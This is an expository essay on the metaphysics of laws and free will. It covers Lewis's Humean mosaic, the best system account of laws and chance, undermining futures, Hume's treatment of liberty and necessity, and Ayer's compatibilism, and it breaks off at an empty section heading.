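# Humean Supervenience and Free Will

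## What does Humean supervenience say?

Humean supervenience is, roughly, the metaphysical thesis that the world consists of an enormous number of particular facts, each about the qualities of one tiny place at one moment, and that these facts settle every other truth about the world. On this view, laws of nature, causes, chances and minds are real, but they are nothing beyond these facts. The American philosopher David Lewis (1941–2001) named the thesis after the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. Jaag and Loew, in *Why Defend Humean Supervenience?*, quote Lewis's remark that much of his work was "a prolonged campaign" on its behalf. Barry Loewer and other philosophers have since developed and amended Lewis's version.

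Humean supervenience matters to free will because of what it implies about laws of nature. An old worry is that if the past and the laws together leave only one way for things to go, nobody ever has a real choice. Much of this worry depends on what a law is. If laws make things happen, it seems that a person would have to overpower them to act differently. Lewis thought that laws are part of the best summary of what happens, including human actions, and don't make any of it happen.

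### The mosaic

Lewis gave his best-known statement of the thesis in 1986, in the introduction to the second volume of his *Philosophical Papers*. Loewer (1996) quotes most of the passage in *Humean Supervenience*. Lewis wrote that the world is "a vast mosaic of local matters of particular fact". It has a geometry, which is a system of distances in space and time between points, and "perfectly natural intrinsic properties" at those points. He added, "All else supervenes on that." Most of these terms are technical.

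A matter of *particular* fact concerns one thing at one place and time, such as the fact that there is an electron here now. It is a general fact that all electrons repel one another, and a claim about necessity that they must do so. Only particular facts go into what philosophers now call the Humean mosaic. The mosaic is the complete arrangement, over all of space and time, of local qualities that involve no necessity or power, so it includes future facts as well as past ones.

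A quality is *local* if a single point can have it. Lewis's examples include the strength of an electromagnetic field at a point and the presence or absence of a particle there. Loewer calls a property "Humean" only if it is local and its presence at one point metaphysically implies nothing about which fundamental properties are present at other places or times. Jaag and Loew call such qualities "loose". Any of them could occur next to any other, like tiles in a mosaic, and the only basic relations between them are distances in space and time.

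*Perfectly natural* properties are the few that mark real divisions in the world. Things that share one are exactly alike in some respect. Lewis suggested mass and charge as examples and left it to physics to complete the list. In *Reduction of Mind*, he gives being a club or a tub or a pub as an example of a property that is not perfectly natural, since different kinds of things have it in different ways. Ned Hall explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis's Metaphysics* that Lewis wanted the list to be minimal, with just enough properties to characterise the whole of reality.

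A thing has an *intrinsic* property because of how that thing is, whatever surrounds it. A stone's mass is intrinsic, but being the heaviest stone on the beach is not, because the stone would lose that property if a heavier one washed up. Lewis made this precise using duplicates, as Weatherson (2015) explains in *Humean Supervenience*. Two things are duplicates when they have the same perfectly natural properties and their parts can be matched one to one, so that matching parts have the same perfectly natural properties and stand in the same perfectly natural relations. A property is intrinsic when no two possible duplicates differ in whether they have it. Hall points out that "natural", "duplicate" and "intrinsic" form a tight circle, each defined with the help of the others. Lewis accepted that he could not define naturalness in neutral terms, and he introduced it through its role in his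 theory.

Humean supervenience leaves open which qualities the mosaic contains. Lewis had physical qualities in mind, but Loewer notes that the thesis is compatible with local qualities that are not physical. It is therefore a different doctrine from materialism, though Lewis held both.

### Supervenience and the pixels

One class of facts supervenes on another when there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* gives the example of a watch's accuracy. Nobody can change how well a watch keeps time without changing its physical make-up, and any two watches with the same make-up keep time equally well. A claim of supervenience covers possible cases as well as actual ones. Even if all the accurate watches in the world happened to be Swiss, accuracy would not supervene on being Swiss, because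 somebody could build an inaccurate Swiss watch.

In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis illustrates the view with a grid of a million tiny spots, or pixels, each light or dark, which together form a picture. The picture exists, and it has features that no pixel has, such as being symmetrical or showing a cube. But the picture can't change unless some pixel changes, and a complete inventory could leave it out. A list of every pixel's position and whether it is light would already include everything that makes it true that there is a symmetrical picture of a cube. This is what Lewis means when he says that the picture is "nothing over and above the pixels". He thinks the same is true of the world, with points of space and time in place of pixels. Weatherson compares the view to a giant video monitor with four dimensions instead of two.

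Lewis thought that supervenience amounts to reduction in cases like this one, where large things supervene on many small ones, and he pointed out that the dependence runs one way. A symmetrical picture stays symmetrical if somebody darkens two pixels that mirror each other, so the pixels can differ while the symmetry does not. But the definition of supervenience does not guarantee a direction. Facts about which pixels are light supervene on facts about which are dark, and vice versa, so neither set is more basic. Hall therefore treats Humean supervenience as a weaker claim than reduction. Jaag and Loew think Lewis meant the stronger claim that everything else is true *in virtue of* the mosaic. Lewis's remarks about the pixels favour their reading. The stronger claim is also the one that matters for free will, because it makes the laws depend on the particular facts, whereas supervenience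 alone leaves open which depends on which.

Humean supervenience becomes controversial when applied to laws and counterfactuals. In *Grid Worlds*, Grant contrasts two kinds of question about a toy world of cells that switch on and off over time. A complete record of the cells obviously answers some questions, such as whether the central cell is on at the seventh moment or whether any cell is always on. Other questions have no obvious answer in the record. Is it a *law* that a cell which is on at one moment is on at the next? If the top-right cell had been on at the start, would the bottom-left cell have been on a moment later? The record doesn't list laws or what would have happened, but Lewis held that it settles these questions too. He defended this largely by offering theories meant to extract the answers, above all the best system account, on which laws are the generalisations in the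 true summary of the mosaic that best balances simplicity and strength.

### Three claims under one name

Philosophers use "Humean" for several ideas that Lewis accepted together, though one can accept some and reject others. Weatherson's paper is the clearest guide to them.

One idea is that there are no necessary connections between distinct things, meaning that each could exist or occur without the other. Lewis turned this idea into a principle about which worlds are possible, where a possible world is a complete way things could be. For any parts of any possible worlds, there is a possible world in which duplicates of those parts sit side by side. For example, people eat bread and people starve, so there is a possible world in which a duplicate of someone eating bread comes just before a duplicate of someone starving. In that world, bread does not nourish. Lewis concluded that the laws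 of nature could have been different.

A second idea is that particular facts fix the laws, chances and causes, which are not themselves basic ingredients of the world. Lewis also held that every contingent truth (every truth that might have been false) is true because of the pattern of fundamental properties and relations. He took this principle to be known without observation. His theories of law and causation explain how that pattern determines the facts about laws and causes.

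The third is locality, the claim that the fundamental qualities in our world belong to points or point-sized things, and that the only fundamental relations are distances in space and time. On this view, the world is a mosaic of tiny tiles, though it could have contained some large indivisible pieces.

Lewis thought that the ban on necessary connections and the reduction of laws and causes hold in every possible world. He defended his theory of causation against stories about wizards and action at a distance, which Weatherson observes makes sense only if the theory is meant to cover strange worlds as well as ordinary ones. But Lewis took locality to be contingent. He conceded that other worlds might contain extra basic relations, or basic properties of things larger than a point, which he called "suchlike rubbish". Since Humean supervenience includes locality, Lewis wrote that the whole thesis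 is "at best a contingent truth", in a passage that Hall, Rabern and Schwarz quote in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contingency of Humean Supervenience*.

Lewis therefore restricted the thesis to worlds like ours, but he had trouble saying which worlds those are. At first he counted a world as like ours if it had no fundamental properties or relations that are missing from ours. He gave up that answer in 1994, persuaded by Sally Haslanger's argument about objects that persist by being wholly present at each moment. Hall, Rabern and Schwarz call his retreat a "bizarre failure of nerve". Weatherson finds the phrase "worlds like ours" unclear but does not think the thesis needs it.

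Weatherson gives a case in which locality fails without any necessary connection. Suppose that in some world Daniels and O'Leary can read each other's thoughts, no signal passes between them, and there is no pattern to who has this ability. Being telepathic partners would then plausibly be a fundamental relation other than distance, and Humean supervenience would be false of that world. But the existence of Daniels doesn't require that of O'Leary, or the reverse. Each has duplicates in worlds where the other is missing, and there is a world with duplicates of both and no telepathy.

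Someone can also accept supervenience without being a Humean. A fatalist who thinks that every truth is necessary has to accept that everything supervenes on the mosaic, because on her view nothing could differ in any respect. Yet she believes in as many necessary connections as anyone could. Weatherson infers that supervenience on the mosaic shows something about what is basic only if we already grant that things can be freely recombined. I think this is right, and it means that a Humean cannot make the case about laws by appealing to supervenience alone.

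For free will, the claim about laws matters most. In *Two Accounts of Laws and Time*, Loewer keeps the mosaic and the reduction of laws to it, but drops Lewis's requirement that everything basic be located at a point, partly because quantum physics poses a problem for that requirement. Earman and Roberts (2005), in *Contact with the Nomic*, use "Humean supervenience" for a thesis about laws alone. A Humean can therefore reject Lewis's requirement and still hold every claim about laws needed in the debate over free will.

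### The rival picture

Non-Humeans believe that there is basic necessity in nature, but they disagree about where it lies. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong put it in a relation between universals, which are properties understood as one and the same thing in all their instances. On his view, it is a law that Fs are Gs because being F necessitates being G, though it could have been otherwise. Sydney Shoemaker and Alexander Bird put the necessity inside the properties, as powers. On their view, it is part of what mass is that a massive body produces an attractive force around it, so mass could not exist and behave otherwise. Tim Maudlin takes laws to be basic entities in a category of their own, which govern the world by producing later states from earlier ones. Hüttemann (2021), in *The Problem of Radical Freedom*, says that on all three views, if it is a law that a system in one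 state moves into a second, the first state constrains the system so that it cannot do anything else. The Humean holds only that systems in the first state do in fact always move into the second.

### Determinism and freedom

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws, entails everything that happens at other times. This entailment is logical, meaning that if the descriptions of that state and of the laws are true, the description of everything else must be true too. The definition does not require the laws to push or produce anything. Loewer stresses that Humeans and non-Humeans alike can accept such entailments, so a Humean can be a determinist. For Lewis, the mosaic settles whether our world is deterministic. It is deterministic if its whole history is so orderly that the laws and the facts about a single moment entail all the rest.

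Loew and Hüttemann (2022), in *Are we free to make the laws?*, understand free will as the ability to do otherwise, which is the ability to act in a way one does not in fact act. A woman who orders tea has this ability if she was able to order coffee. Loew and Hüttemann point out that neither the fact that she will order tea nor the fact that the past and the laws entail this is enough by itself to show that she is unable to order anything else. Anyone who thinks determinism removes the ability therefore needs a further premise. The consequence argument, the best-known attempt to supply one, adds that neither the past nor the laws are up to us.

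Compatibilism is the view that free will could exist in a deterministic world. Compatibilists need not believe that our world is deterministic or that anybody is free. Incompatibilists deny compatibilism. Some of them conclude that nobody has free will. Others are libertarians, in a sense unrelated to politics. Botham, in *Libertarianism*, defines this view as incompatibilism together with the claim that someone actually performs a free action. Libertarians must therefore hold that determinism is false.

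None of these positions on freedom includes an account of what laws are, and some empiricists have thought that this omission explains the whole dispute. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer, whom Hüttemann quotes, wrote in 1954 that the facts about causation come down to events of one type occurring along with events of another. "The rest is only metaphor", he added, and he blamed the metaphor for the apparent conflict between causality and freedom. Lewis's mosaic makes this idea much more exact. It raises the question of whether laws can take a choice away from anyone if they only describe what happens, including what people choose to do.

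## What did Hume himself hold about necessity and liberty?

Hume discusses necessity in the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) and the *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). In both books he first asks what people mean when they say that a cause must produce its effect, and then applies the answer to free will. In *Of Liberty and Necessity*, he complains that people "begin at the wrong end" when they start with the will, and says they should first find out what necessity is in "brute unintelligent matter."

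### The search for necessity

Hume held that every idea is a copy of some earlier impression, his word for anything we directly sense or feel. To learn what the idea of necessary connection contains, we therefore have to find the impression it came from. Hume carries out this search in the *Treatise* section *Of the idea of necessary connexion*. The version in the *Enquiry*, *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion*, covers the will in more detail.

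Hume begins with external objects. When one billiard ball strikes another, we perceive only the first arriving and the second rolling away, and nothing that forces the second to move. He argues that if we could see the power in a cause, we could foresee its effect the first time we met it. But someone who had never seen a collision could not tell from looking at the moving ball what would happen next.

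Hume denies that we perceive a power in ourselves when we move our limbs. He argues that we learn only from experience that the movement follows the wish, just as we learn that heat follows flame. If we perceived how the will works on the body, we would understand why it moves the tongue and fingers but not the heart or liver. The will also moves the arm only through muscles, nerves and "animal spirits" (a fluid that physiologists of the time believed ran through the nerves), and a person who raises an arm is aware of none of them. Hume's last example is a man suddenly struck with palsy, who tries to lift his dead arm and feels as much in command of it as a healthy man would. The palsied man has no power over the arm, and Hume holds that consciousness never deceives, so he concludes that neither man is conscious of a power.

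These arguments set a demanding standard, because Hume assumes that perceiving a power means perceiving enough to know its effect in advance. An opponent might say that we feel something weaker, such as the effort of pushing against a weight. Hume discusses effort in a note and grants that it enters into the everyday idea of power. But he replies that we also attribute power to lifeless matter, and that only experience teaches us what an effort will achieve. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that effort acquaints us with necessity, but it does not show that we have no experience of agency.

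No single case, then, supplies the impression. Yet after seeing many similar collisions, we call the two events connected. Hume concludes that the repetition has changed the observer, not the balls, since each collision is separate from the others and could have happened without them. After enough repetitions, the sight of the first ball leads the mind by habit to expect the second to move, and we feel this transition. That feeling is the impression he was looking for. "Necessity is something, that exists in the mind, not in objects", he writes in the *Treatise*, and he calls this the most violent paradox in the book. He thinks we place necessity in objects because the mind tends to "spread itself" on the things around it.

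Hume defines "cause" in two ways. On the regularity definition, a cause precedes and is next to its effect, and all objects like the cause precede and are next to objects like the effect. On the mental definition, a cause precedes and is next to its effect, and the idea of either leads the mind to form the idea of the other. Hume describes these as two views of the same relation, but a regularity that nobody ever notices fits only the regularity definition. In *Hume's "Two Definitions"*, Paul Russell takes the mental definition to describe causation as we find it in our perceptions, and argues that necessity is essential to both definitions.

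In the *Enquiry* Hume adds a clause to the regularity definition: "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". He introduces it with "in other words", but the two are not equivalent. If one town clock always strikes just before another, the strikes fit the regularity definition, yet stopping the earlier clock would not silence the later one. Lewis later built his theory of causation on this counterfactual idea.

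### Necessity in human conduct

If necessity consists of regular conjunction and the inference we draw from it, observation can settle whether human actions are necessary. In the *Treatise* section *Of liberty and necessity*, Hume asks whether actions regularly go with certain motives, characters and circumstances, and whether we infer the actions from them. He thinks everybody's behaviour shows that both are true. A prisoner with no money or influence learns that the gaoler's obstinacy prevents his escape as much as the walls do, and he would rather work on the stone and iron than on the gaoler. In the *Enquiry*, a man who leaves a purse of gold on the pavement at Charing Cross at noon may as well expect it to fly away like a feather as to find it there an hour later.

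Hume knows that people are often unpredictable, and he compares them to clocks. When a clock stops, a peasant says only that it does not always go right, while a clockmaker finds a grain of dust in the works. Similarly, an obliging man who gives a peevish answer may have a toothache. Hume infers that every irregularity in people and clocks has hidden causes.

This inference is less convincing than the examples. They show that conduct is regular enough for us to rely on, whereas determinism allows no exceptions. Hume also says that some conjunctions are more constant than others, though the kind of necessity is the same. He therefore reconciles liberty with the regularity and predictability of conduct. Whether liberty survives if the past and the laws of nature entail every act is a further question.

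Hume takes the modest regularity that everyone already finds in human behaviour and claims that we have no idea of anything more in falling stones. He does not claim that the will is subject to the compulsion we imagine in stones. In *The same subject continu'd*, the next section of the *Treatise*, he writes, "I change, therefore, nothing in the receiv'd systems, with regard to the will", and says that he has changed the accepted view only of matter.

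### Two kinds of liberty

The same section distinguishes *liberty of spontaneity*, the absence of violence or constraint, from *liberty of indifference*, the absence of necessity and causes. Hume thinks that liberty of spontaneity is the only kind we need to preserve, and that people confuse it with the other. On his definitions, liberty of indifference is the same as chance, which he denies exists. So he attacks "the doctrine of liberty" in the *Treatise*, while in the *Enquiry* he reserves the word for something he accepts and calls his work a "reconciling project", though his view of the facts is much the same in both books.

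Liberty in the accepted sense is a power to act or not to act, according to what the will determines. We may stay at rest if we choose to, or move if we choose to. Hume calls this liberty "hypothetical" and says that everyone who is not a prisoner in chains has it. It does not require that we could have chosen differently if every cause of our choice had been the same.

Many people feel that they could have acted otherwise. Hume traces this feeling to the difference between acting and watching. A spectator can usually infer what we will do from our motives and character, but while we are acting we feel a certain looseness, as if the will could move either way. If someone denies this, we try again and do the opposite. But our motive is then the desire to prove our liberty, and a spectator who knew of it could have predicted the result. This change in circumstances undermines the second trial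 as evidence of indifference, though it does not show that indifference is impossible.

Hume goes on to argue that morality needs necessity as well as liberty. An act is over in a moment, so we can blame the person for it only if it came from something lasting in her character. If it had no cause in her, she would be as innocent after "the most horrid crime" as on the day of her birth. He points out that we do not blame people for what they do by accident or in ignorance, that we blame them less for hasty acts than for planned ones, and that we forgive those who repent and reform. Rewards and punishments also presuppose that motives regularly influence what people do. This makes a good case that responsibility requires a dependable link between character and action. But a dependable link can have exceptions, so a libertarian who thinks that character inclines us without settling what we do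 can accept most of his argument.

Hume also states an objection that he does not answer fully. If every volition belongs to a chain of necessary causes going back to the beginning of the world, then "while we act, we are, at the same time, acted upon". In its religious form, the objection is that the Creator would be answerable for our crimes, as a man who lights the fuse of a mine is answerable for the explosion however long the fuse. Hume replies that such remote speculation cannot remove our natural feelings of blame, just as the thought that everything is for the best does not console a man who has been robbed. This explains why we would go on blaming each other, but does not show that we would be right to. Hume also admits that he cannot explain how God escapes being the author of sin.

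### Did Hume deny that there are hidden powers?

On the traditional reading, Hume thought that causation is nothing more than regular succession together with our habit of expecting it. Since the 1980s, defenders of a "New Hume" have disputed this. Kenneth Richman sets out their position in his introduction to the essay collection *The New Hume Debate* (Read and Richman 2000). Galen Strawson holds that Hume took it for granted that causal power exists, "although we are entirely ignorant of its ultimate nature". John Wright and Janet Broughton read him in similar ways. On this view, Hume denied only that we can know what the power is like.

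New Humeans can cite passages from Hume in their support. In the *Enquiry* he writes that the force which drives the whole machine of nature "is entirely concealed from us". In the *Treatise* he is "ready to allow" that objects may have qualities we know nothing about, and he does not mind if people call these "power". New Humeans add that Hume distinguishes between conceiving a thing and merely supposing that it exists, so perhaps we can suppose that something underlies the regularities even though we have no impression from which to form a clear idea of it.

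Kenneth Winkler objects that Hume's theory of ideas seems to have no exceptions, so a word with no impression behind it should have no meaning. Beebee (2013) holds in *David Hume* that the hidden power is "cognitively idle" in Hume's philosophy, unlike the belief in external objects, to which Strawson compares it. Peter Millican argues in *Hume, causal realism, and causal science* that Hume's treatment of liberty and necessity is among the most damaging evidence against the New Hume. He has since defended the regularity reading at length in *Hume as Regularity Theorist—After All!* (2024). Simon Blackburn offers a third reading, on which we project our own habits of inference onto the world when we speak of necessity.

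Millican's point about liberty is persuasive about the meaning of "necessity". Hume argues that actions are necessary in the same sense as collisions because both show the same regularity and prompt the same inference. That argument fails if "necessity" also stands for a hidden tie that might be present in collisions and absent from actions. But the texts on liberty do not prove that Hume thought there was nothing hidden in nature. In *The same subject continu'd* he says that he may be mistaken about matter and would be glad to be instructed, and that this makes no difference to religion. A hidden tie would make a difference to freedom, however, if it also bound our motives to our acts. To remove that worry, one has to deny that the tie exists, not just show that we have no idea of it.

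Lewis did deny necessary connections, and the supervenience thesis is his, not Hume's. Hume's remark that events "seem entirely loose and separate" comes at the end of an inquiry into the origin of the idea of necessary connection. He has no theory of perfectly natural properties at points, and no list of possible worlds. Loewer suggests that one could read into Hume a kind of supervenience on impressions in the mind, whose kinds would be the fundamental properties, but he finds that version "not at all plausible". Lewis also had different reasons for his view, since he wanted to resist philosophical arguments that the world contains more than physics describes. Strawson (2015), in *'Humeanism'*, doubts that the label "Humean" suits the denial of necessary connections, and notes that Lewis raised a doubt about it too. Lewis told Strawson in a letter that he was a "neutral bystander" on how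 to interpret Hume.

### Ayer and the metaphor of compulsion

Ayer gave Hume's reconciliation its best-known modern form in *Freedom and Necessity*, an essay in his 1954 collection that Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. He begins with a dilemma for anyone who thinks that a free choice must have no cause. If it is an accident that I choose as I do, it is irrational to hold me responsible. If it is not an accident, there is presumably a causal explanation, and we are back with determinism. Appealing to my character does not help, because we can ask the same question about how I came to have it.

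Ayer concludes that freedom is the opposite of constraint, and that causes do not always constrain. If a man points a pistol at my head, I can still disobey, but he has compelled me if no reasonable person would be expected to refuse. A kleptomaniac is not free because he would steal no matter what he decided, whereas an ordinary thief would have refrained if he had decided to. The thief's decision also has causes, but Ayer thinks this is irrelevant. For Ayer, saying that I could have acted otherwise means that I would have done so if I had chosen to, that my action was voluntary in a way the kleptomaniac's is not, and that nobody compelled me to choose as I did.

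Ayer uses his account of causation to answer the worry that the causes of the thief's choice necessitate it. On this account, when a psychoanalyst traces my behaviour to a childhood experience, this means only that people who have had such experiences generally go on to behave in such ways. He thinks we speak metaphorically of causes compelling their effects because we confuse causes with logical proofs, think of force in terms of pushing and striking, and picture one event as having authority over another, like a master over a servant.

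This answer has two gaps. If causes compel only metaphorically, this is as true of the kleptomaniac's impulse as of the thief's decision, so the difference between them must lie elsewhere. Ayer puts it in whether deliberation affects what the person does. That is a plausible place to look, but a philosopher who believed in governing laws could draw the same distinction. Ayer's account of constraint therefore gets little support from his account of causation.

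The other gap is between "nothing compelled me" and "I could have done otherwise". The absence of compulsion removes one reason to think I lacked the ability to do otherwise, but it does not show that I had it. Ayer's conditional does not show it either, since it may be true that I would have refrained if I had chosen to, although I was unable to choose to. The philosopher C. A. Campbell makes a related complaint in the lecture *Has the Self "Free Will"?* He argues that willing an act cannot be enough for responsibility, because even "the most unfortunate victim of heredity or environment" usually wills what he does.

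Hume does not need to close this gap, since he claims only the hypothetical power. Ayer does, because he starts from the ordinary thought that we are responsible only if we could have acted otherwise. Even if nothing pushed the thief into his choice, the laws and earlier conditions may still imply it, and Hüttemann points out that a Humean can call it necessary in that sense. Ayer responds to the fear that we are prisoners of fate by saying that our actions are causes too, so if they were different, their consequences would be different. That is true, but it does not address the fear that our actions could not have been different.

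## How can there be laws and chances if nothing makes things happen?

Ayer took causal laws to be general truths about which types of event occur together. But many such truths are not laws, so a Humean needs a way to tell the two apart without appealing to necessity. Lewis's solution is the best system account. He later extended it to chance, which gave him more trouble than any other part of his metaphysics.

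### Why a true regularity is not enough

On the simplest Humean theory, a law is any true generalisation of the form "all Fs are Gs". Beebee (2000), in *The Non-Governing Conception of Laws of Nature*, describes a seminar room in which everybody is a philosopher. That generalisation is true, but only by accident, so it does not seem to be a law.

A generalisation can fail to be a law even if it doesn't mention a particular room or date. Loewer borrows two examples from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach: there are no solid one-ton spheres of uranium, and there are no solid one-ton spheres of gold. Even if both are true of the whole of history, only the one about uranium seems to be a law. A ton of fissile uranium would start a chain reaction before anyone could finish assembling the sphere. Gold is stable, so if no such sphere ever exists, that is only because nobody makes one.

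Regularities with a single instance are just as troublesome. Suppose that only one zebra in all of history has exactly forty-three stripes, and it drowns. Then every zebra with exactly forty-three stripes drowns. We can describe almost any object in enough detail that nothing else fits the description, so the simple theory would count accidental facts about it as laws.

Some regularities have no instances. Logicians count "all Fs are Gs" as true when there are no Fs, so it is true that all dragons like tea, and also that all dragons hate it. Requiring a law to have instances would exclude these regularities, but Loewer points out that it would also exclude the ideal gas law, which describes molecules that take up no room and do not attract one another, unlike those of any real gas.

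In each case, we cannot tell whether the generalisation is a law by inspecting it on its own. Armstrong concluded that a law must contain something more, a necessity linking F to G. Lewis thought instead that we should look at how the generalisation fits with all the other truths.

### The best summary

The idea goes back to John Stuart Mill in 1843. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, wrote in 1928 that "if we knew everything, we should still want to systematize our knowledge", and that the general axioms of the resulting system would be the fundamental laws. A system's axioms are the statements it starts from, and its theorems are whatever follows from them. In Lewis's 1973 version, which Beebee quotes along with Ramsey's, a contingent generalisation is a law if and only if it is an axiom or theorem of each true system that achieves a best combination of simplicity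 and strength.

Beebee explains Humean laws with a story. God wants to teach us every particular fact, so he lists them all in a Big Book of Facts, but the list is far too long for anyone to learn. He notices that an object's mass and acceleration always fix the force on it, so he writes "force equals mass times acceleration" at the front and crosses out the separate entries about force. He continues until adding another axiom would make the book harder to use without shortening the list by much. The laws are the generalisations that follow from the axioms at the front.

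There is a trade-off between a system's simplicity and its strength. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature*, a system can be as strong as we like if every truth is an axiom, or very simple if its only axiom is that 2 + 2 = 4. Lewis measured strength by how many possibilities a system excludes. Suppose, for example, that in a row of twenty cells, each either dark or light, cells 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 are dark and the rest are light. This is one of 1,048,576 possible ways to colour the row.

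| Candidate system | Axioms | Colourings it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A list of every cell's colour | 20 | 1 |
| "A cell is dark if and only if its number is a multiple of three" | 1 | 1 |
| "No two neighbouring cells are dark" | 1 | 17,711 |
| "Some cells are dark" | 1 | 1,048,575 |

The multiple-of-three rule is as strong as the full list and much simpler. The rule about neighbours is also true and simple, but it allows thousands of colourings, and "some cells are dark" excludes only the row with no dark cells. The multiple-of-three rule is therefore the best system. It implies that no two neighbouring cells are dark, so that is a law of this little world.

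Now suppose cell 13 is also dark. The multiple-of-three rule is then false, and a false system is not a candidate however simple it is. One remaining candidate is the rule that every multiple of three is dark, which allows 16,384 colourings. Another is the rule that a cell is dark if and only if its number is 13 or a multiple of three, which allows only one colouring but is a little more complicated. Lewis gave no formula for weighing simplicity against strength, and in such a small world people could reasonably disagree about which system is better. If the weaker one is better, "every multiple of 13 is dark" is true, because cell 13 is its only instance in the row, but it is not a law, because it does not follow from the system.

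The rule did not stop cell 13 from being dark. It would have been a law only if cell 13 had been light, which is why Humeans say the laws depend on the facts.

The account handles the earlier cases in the same way. Loewer thinks it plausible that quantum theory, together with a description of uranium, entails that there are no one-ton uranium spheres. It does not entail that there are no gold ones, and adding that claim as an axiom would make the system much more complicated but only slightly more informative. A generalisation with no instances can be a law if it follows from axioms that are included for the information they give about other things, but nothing in physics would yield either claim about dragons.

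The account also explains how there can be deterministic laws that do not make anything happen. The rule that each cell has the same colour as the cell three places before it leaves eight colourings open, but the rule and the colours of the first three cells together imply the colours of the other seventeen. Beebee notes that in a deterministic world the list of facts in God's book could shrink to a statement of the initial conditions. Everything else would follow from these and the axioms, although the axioms only summarise what happens.

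### What such laws can do

In his 1996 defence of Lewis, Loewer lists thirteen things that people expect of laws and asks how many of them Lewis's laws provide. Lewis's laws are true, differ from accidents, are worth knowing, and are plausibly what physicists are looking for. Fred Dretske suggested that instances could not confirm a Humean law, any more than one dime from Smith's pocket makes it likely that the other coins there are dimes. Loewer replies that a scientist who initially gives simple, strong theories a substantial probability will take their instances as evidence for them, whatever she thinks laws are.

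Lewis's laws fail to meet two of the expectations. They do not govern events, but Loewer thinks this is no great loss, because nobody supposes that laws literally govern anything. The other failure seems more serious to him. Physicists combine a set of laws with any starting conditions that do not contradict them, but John Earman described a world that contains only one particle, moving for ever at a constant velocity. Its history obeys Newton's laws, but on Lewis's account they are not the laws of that world, because "all particles move at a constant velocity" is much simpler and just as informative. Loewer accepts that a Humean has to say this, though physicists can still calculate what Newton's equations imply for a lone particle. Critics also object that a summary cannot explain the events it summarises, which is a reason to doubt Humean supervenience as a whole.

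### Chance as part of the summary

Some laws of physics give only probabilities. A tritium atom, for example, has a certain chance of decaying within a given period. Many non-Humeans think of chance as a propensity, a basic tendency in things to produce one outcome or another, but the Humean mosaic contains no such tendencies.

The other obvious option is to identify chance with frequency, the proportion of cases in which an outcome occurs. This fails when there are few cases. If someone makes a coin, tosses it once and melts it down, the frequency of heads is either zero or one, although the chance was presumably about a half. According to *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), short sequences like this led Karl Popper to turn from frequencies to propensities.

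Lewis's solution was to let the candidate systems include statements about chance, and to judge them by their fit as well as their simplicity and strength. A system fits better the more probable it makes the actual course of events. The chances are the probabilities that the best system's laws assign. The melted coin can then have a chance of one half, because the best system covers coins in general, or the particles in them.

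Loewer (2007), in *Laws and Natural Properties*, considers a series of twenty tosses with sixteen heads and four tails in no particular order. A full description would be long, but the statement that each toss has an independent 0.8 chance of landing heads is short, and it gives this exact series a probability of about 1 in 22,000. A chance of 0.5 would give it a probability of about 1 in a million, so the 0.8 theory fits about forty-seven times better, although neither theory excludes any series. Lewis also ruled out systems that state the outcome of an event while giving it a chance below one. Otherwise a system could combine the chances with a list of results.

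Fit is harder to measure for a whole universe. As Loewer points out, any plausible theory gives the complete history of our world an infinitesimal probability, so comparing these probabilities may not show which theory fits better. Loewer believes statisticians already know roughly how to solve this problem. Unlike Lewis, he also thinks a deterministic world can have chances between zero and one, as in the Mentaculus, the probability map of the world he developed with David Albert.

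### The Principal Principle and undermining futures

A theory of chance has to explain why chances should guide our expectations. Lewis stated this connection in his Principal Principle. In the version given in Vranas's *Who's Afraid of Undermining?*, one's confidence in A should be x per cent, given that the chance of A is x per cent and given any admissible evidence. Admissible evidence is, roughly, evidence that bears on A only through its chance. The record of past coin tosses is admissible, but a reliable prophecy of the next toss is not. If you are sure that a coin is fair, you should be 50 per cent confident of heads even if the last ten tosses were all tails.

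In *The package deal account of laws and properties (PDA)*, Loewer cites Lewis's remark that he could "see dimly but well enough" why Humean chances should guide belief. The rough idea is that these chances summarise what happens, so it is unsurprising that people do well by following them. The problem is that a summary of everything that happens also includes information about the future.

Suppose a world's entire history consists of a thousand tosses of one coin, 507 of which land heads, in no pattern. According to its best system, T, each toss has an independent chance of one half of landing heads. The chance of all thousand landing heads is therefore (1/2)^1000, or about 1 in 10^301. But if all the tosses had landed heads, the best system would have been "every toss lands heads", and T would have been false. T therefore gives a positive chance to a history in which T is false. Lewis called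 such courses of events undermining futures.

This leads to a contradiction. By the Principal Principle, someone who supposes that T is true should have a tiny but positive confidence that every toss lands heads. By Humean supervenience, T cannot be true if every toss lands heads, so her confidence should be zero. Lewis called chance the "big bad bug" in his programme and feared for years that this problem would defeat it.

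Lewis offered a repair in 1994, in *Humean Supervenience Debugged*, using a proposal by Michael Thau and Ned Hall. On their New Principle, someone who supposes that T is true should set her confidence in A equal to the chance that T gives to A *on the condition that T is true*. This conditional chance is the chance that A and T are both true, divided by the chance that T is true. If A is a thousand heads, A and T cannot both be true, so the conditional chance is zero and the contradiction disappears.

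The New Principle changes ordinary expectations very little. Suppose that T stays the best system as long as there are between 450 and 550 heads. A few histories in this range, such as strict alternation, would have a simpler description, but they are too rare to matter. According to T, the chance of a total in that range is about 99.86 per cent. The New Principle therefore raises our confidence in any particular irregular history within the range by about one part in seven hundred, and our confidence in heads on a single toss should still be exactly one half. Lewis concluded that the old principle is a very good approximation, and that nothing could satisfy it perfectly.

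Some philosophers think Lewis gave up too much. Vranas argues that the original Principal Principle may not contradict Humean supervenience. In *Undermining Undermined*, Roberts also defends Humean chance without changing the account of chance.

Even if the repair works, a Humean still has to say, oddly, that a fair coin could not land heads on every toss there ever is. In *Humeanism and the pragmatic turn*, Loew, Jaag and Hicks describe Alison Fernandes's objection that scientists take seriously the possibility that chances and frequencies differ radically. The problem is smaller than it first seems, because in a world with enough tosses, a run of a thousand heads somewhere would not change the best system. Humean chances can therefore differ wildly from the frequencies in any small part of history, though not from those in history as a whole.

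### Which words may the summary use?

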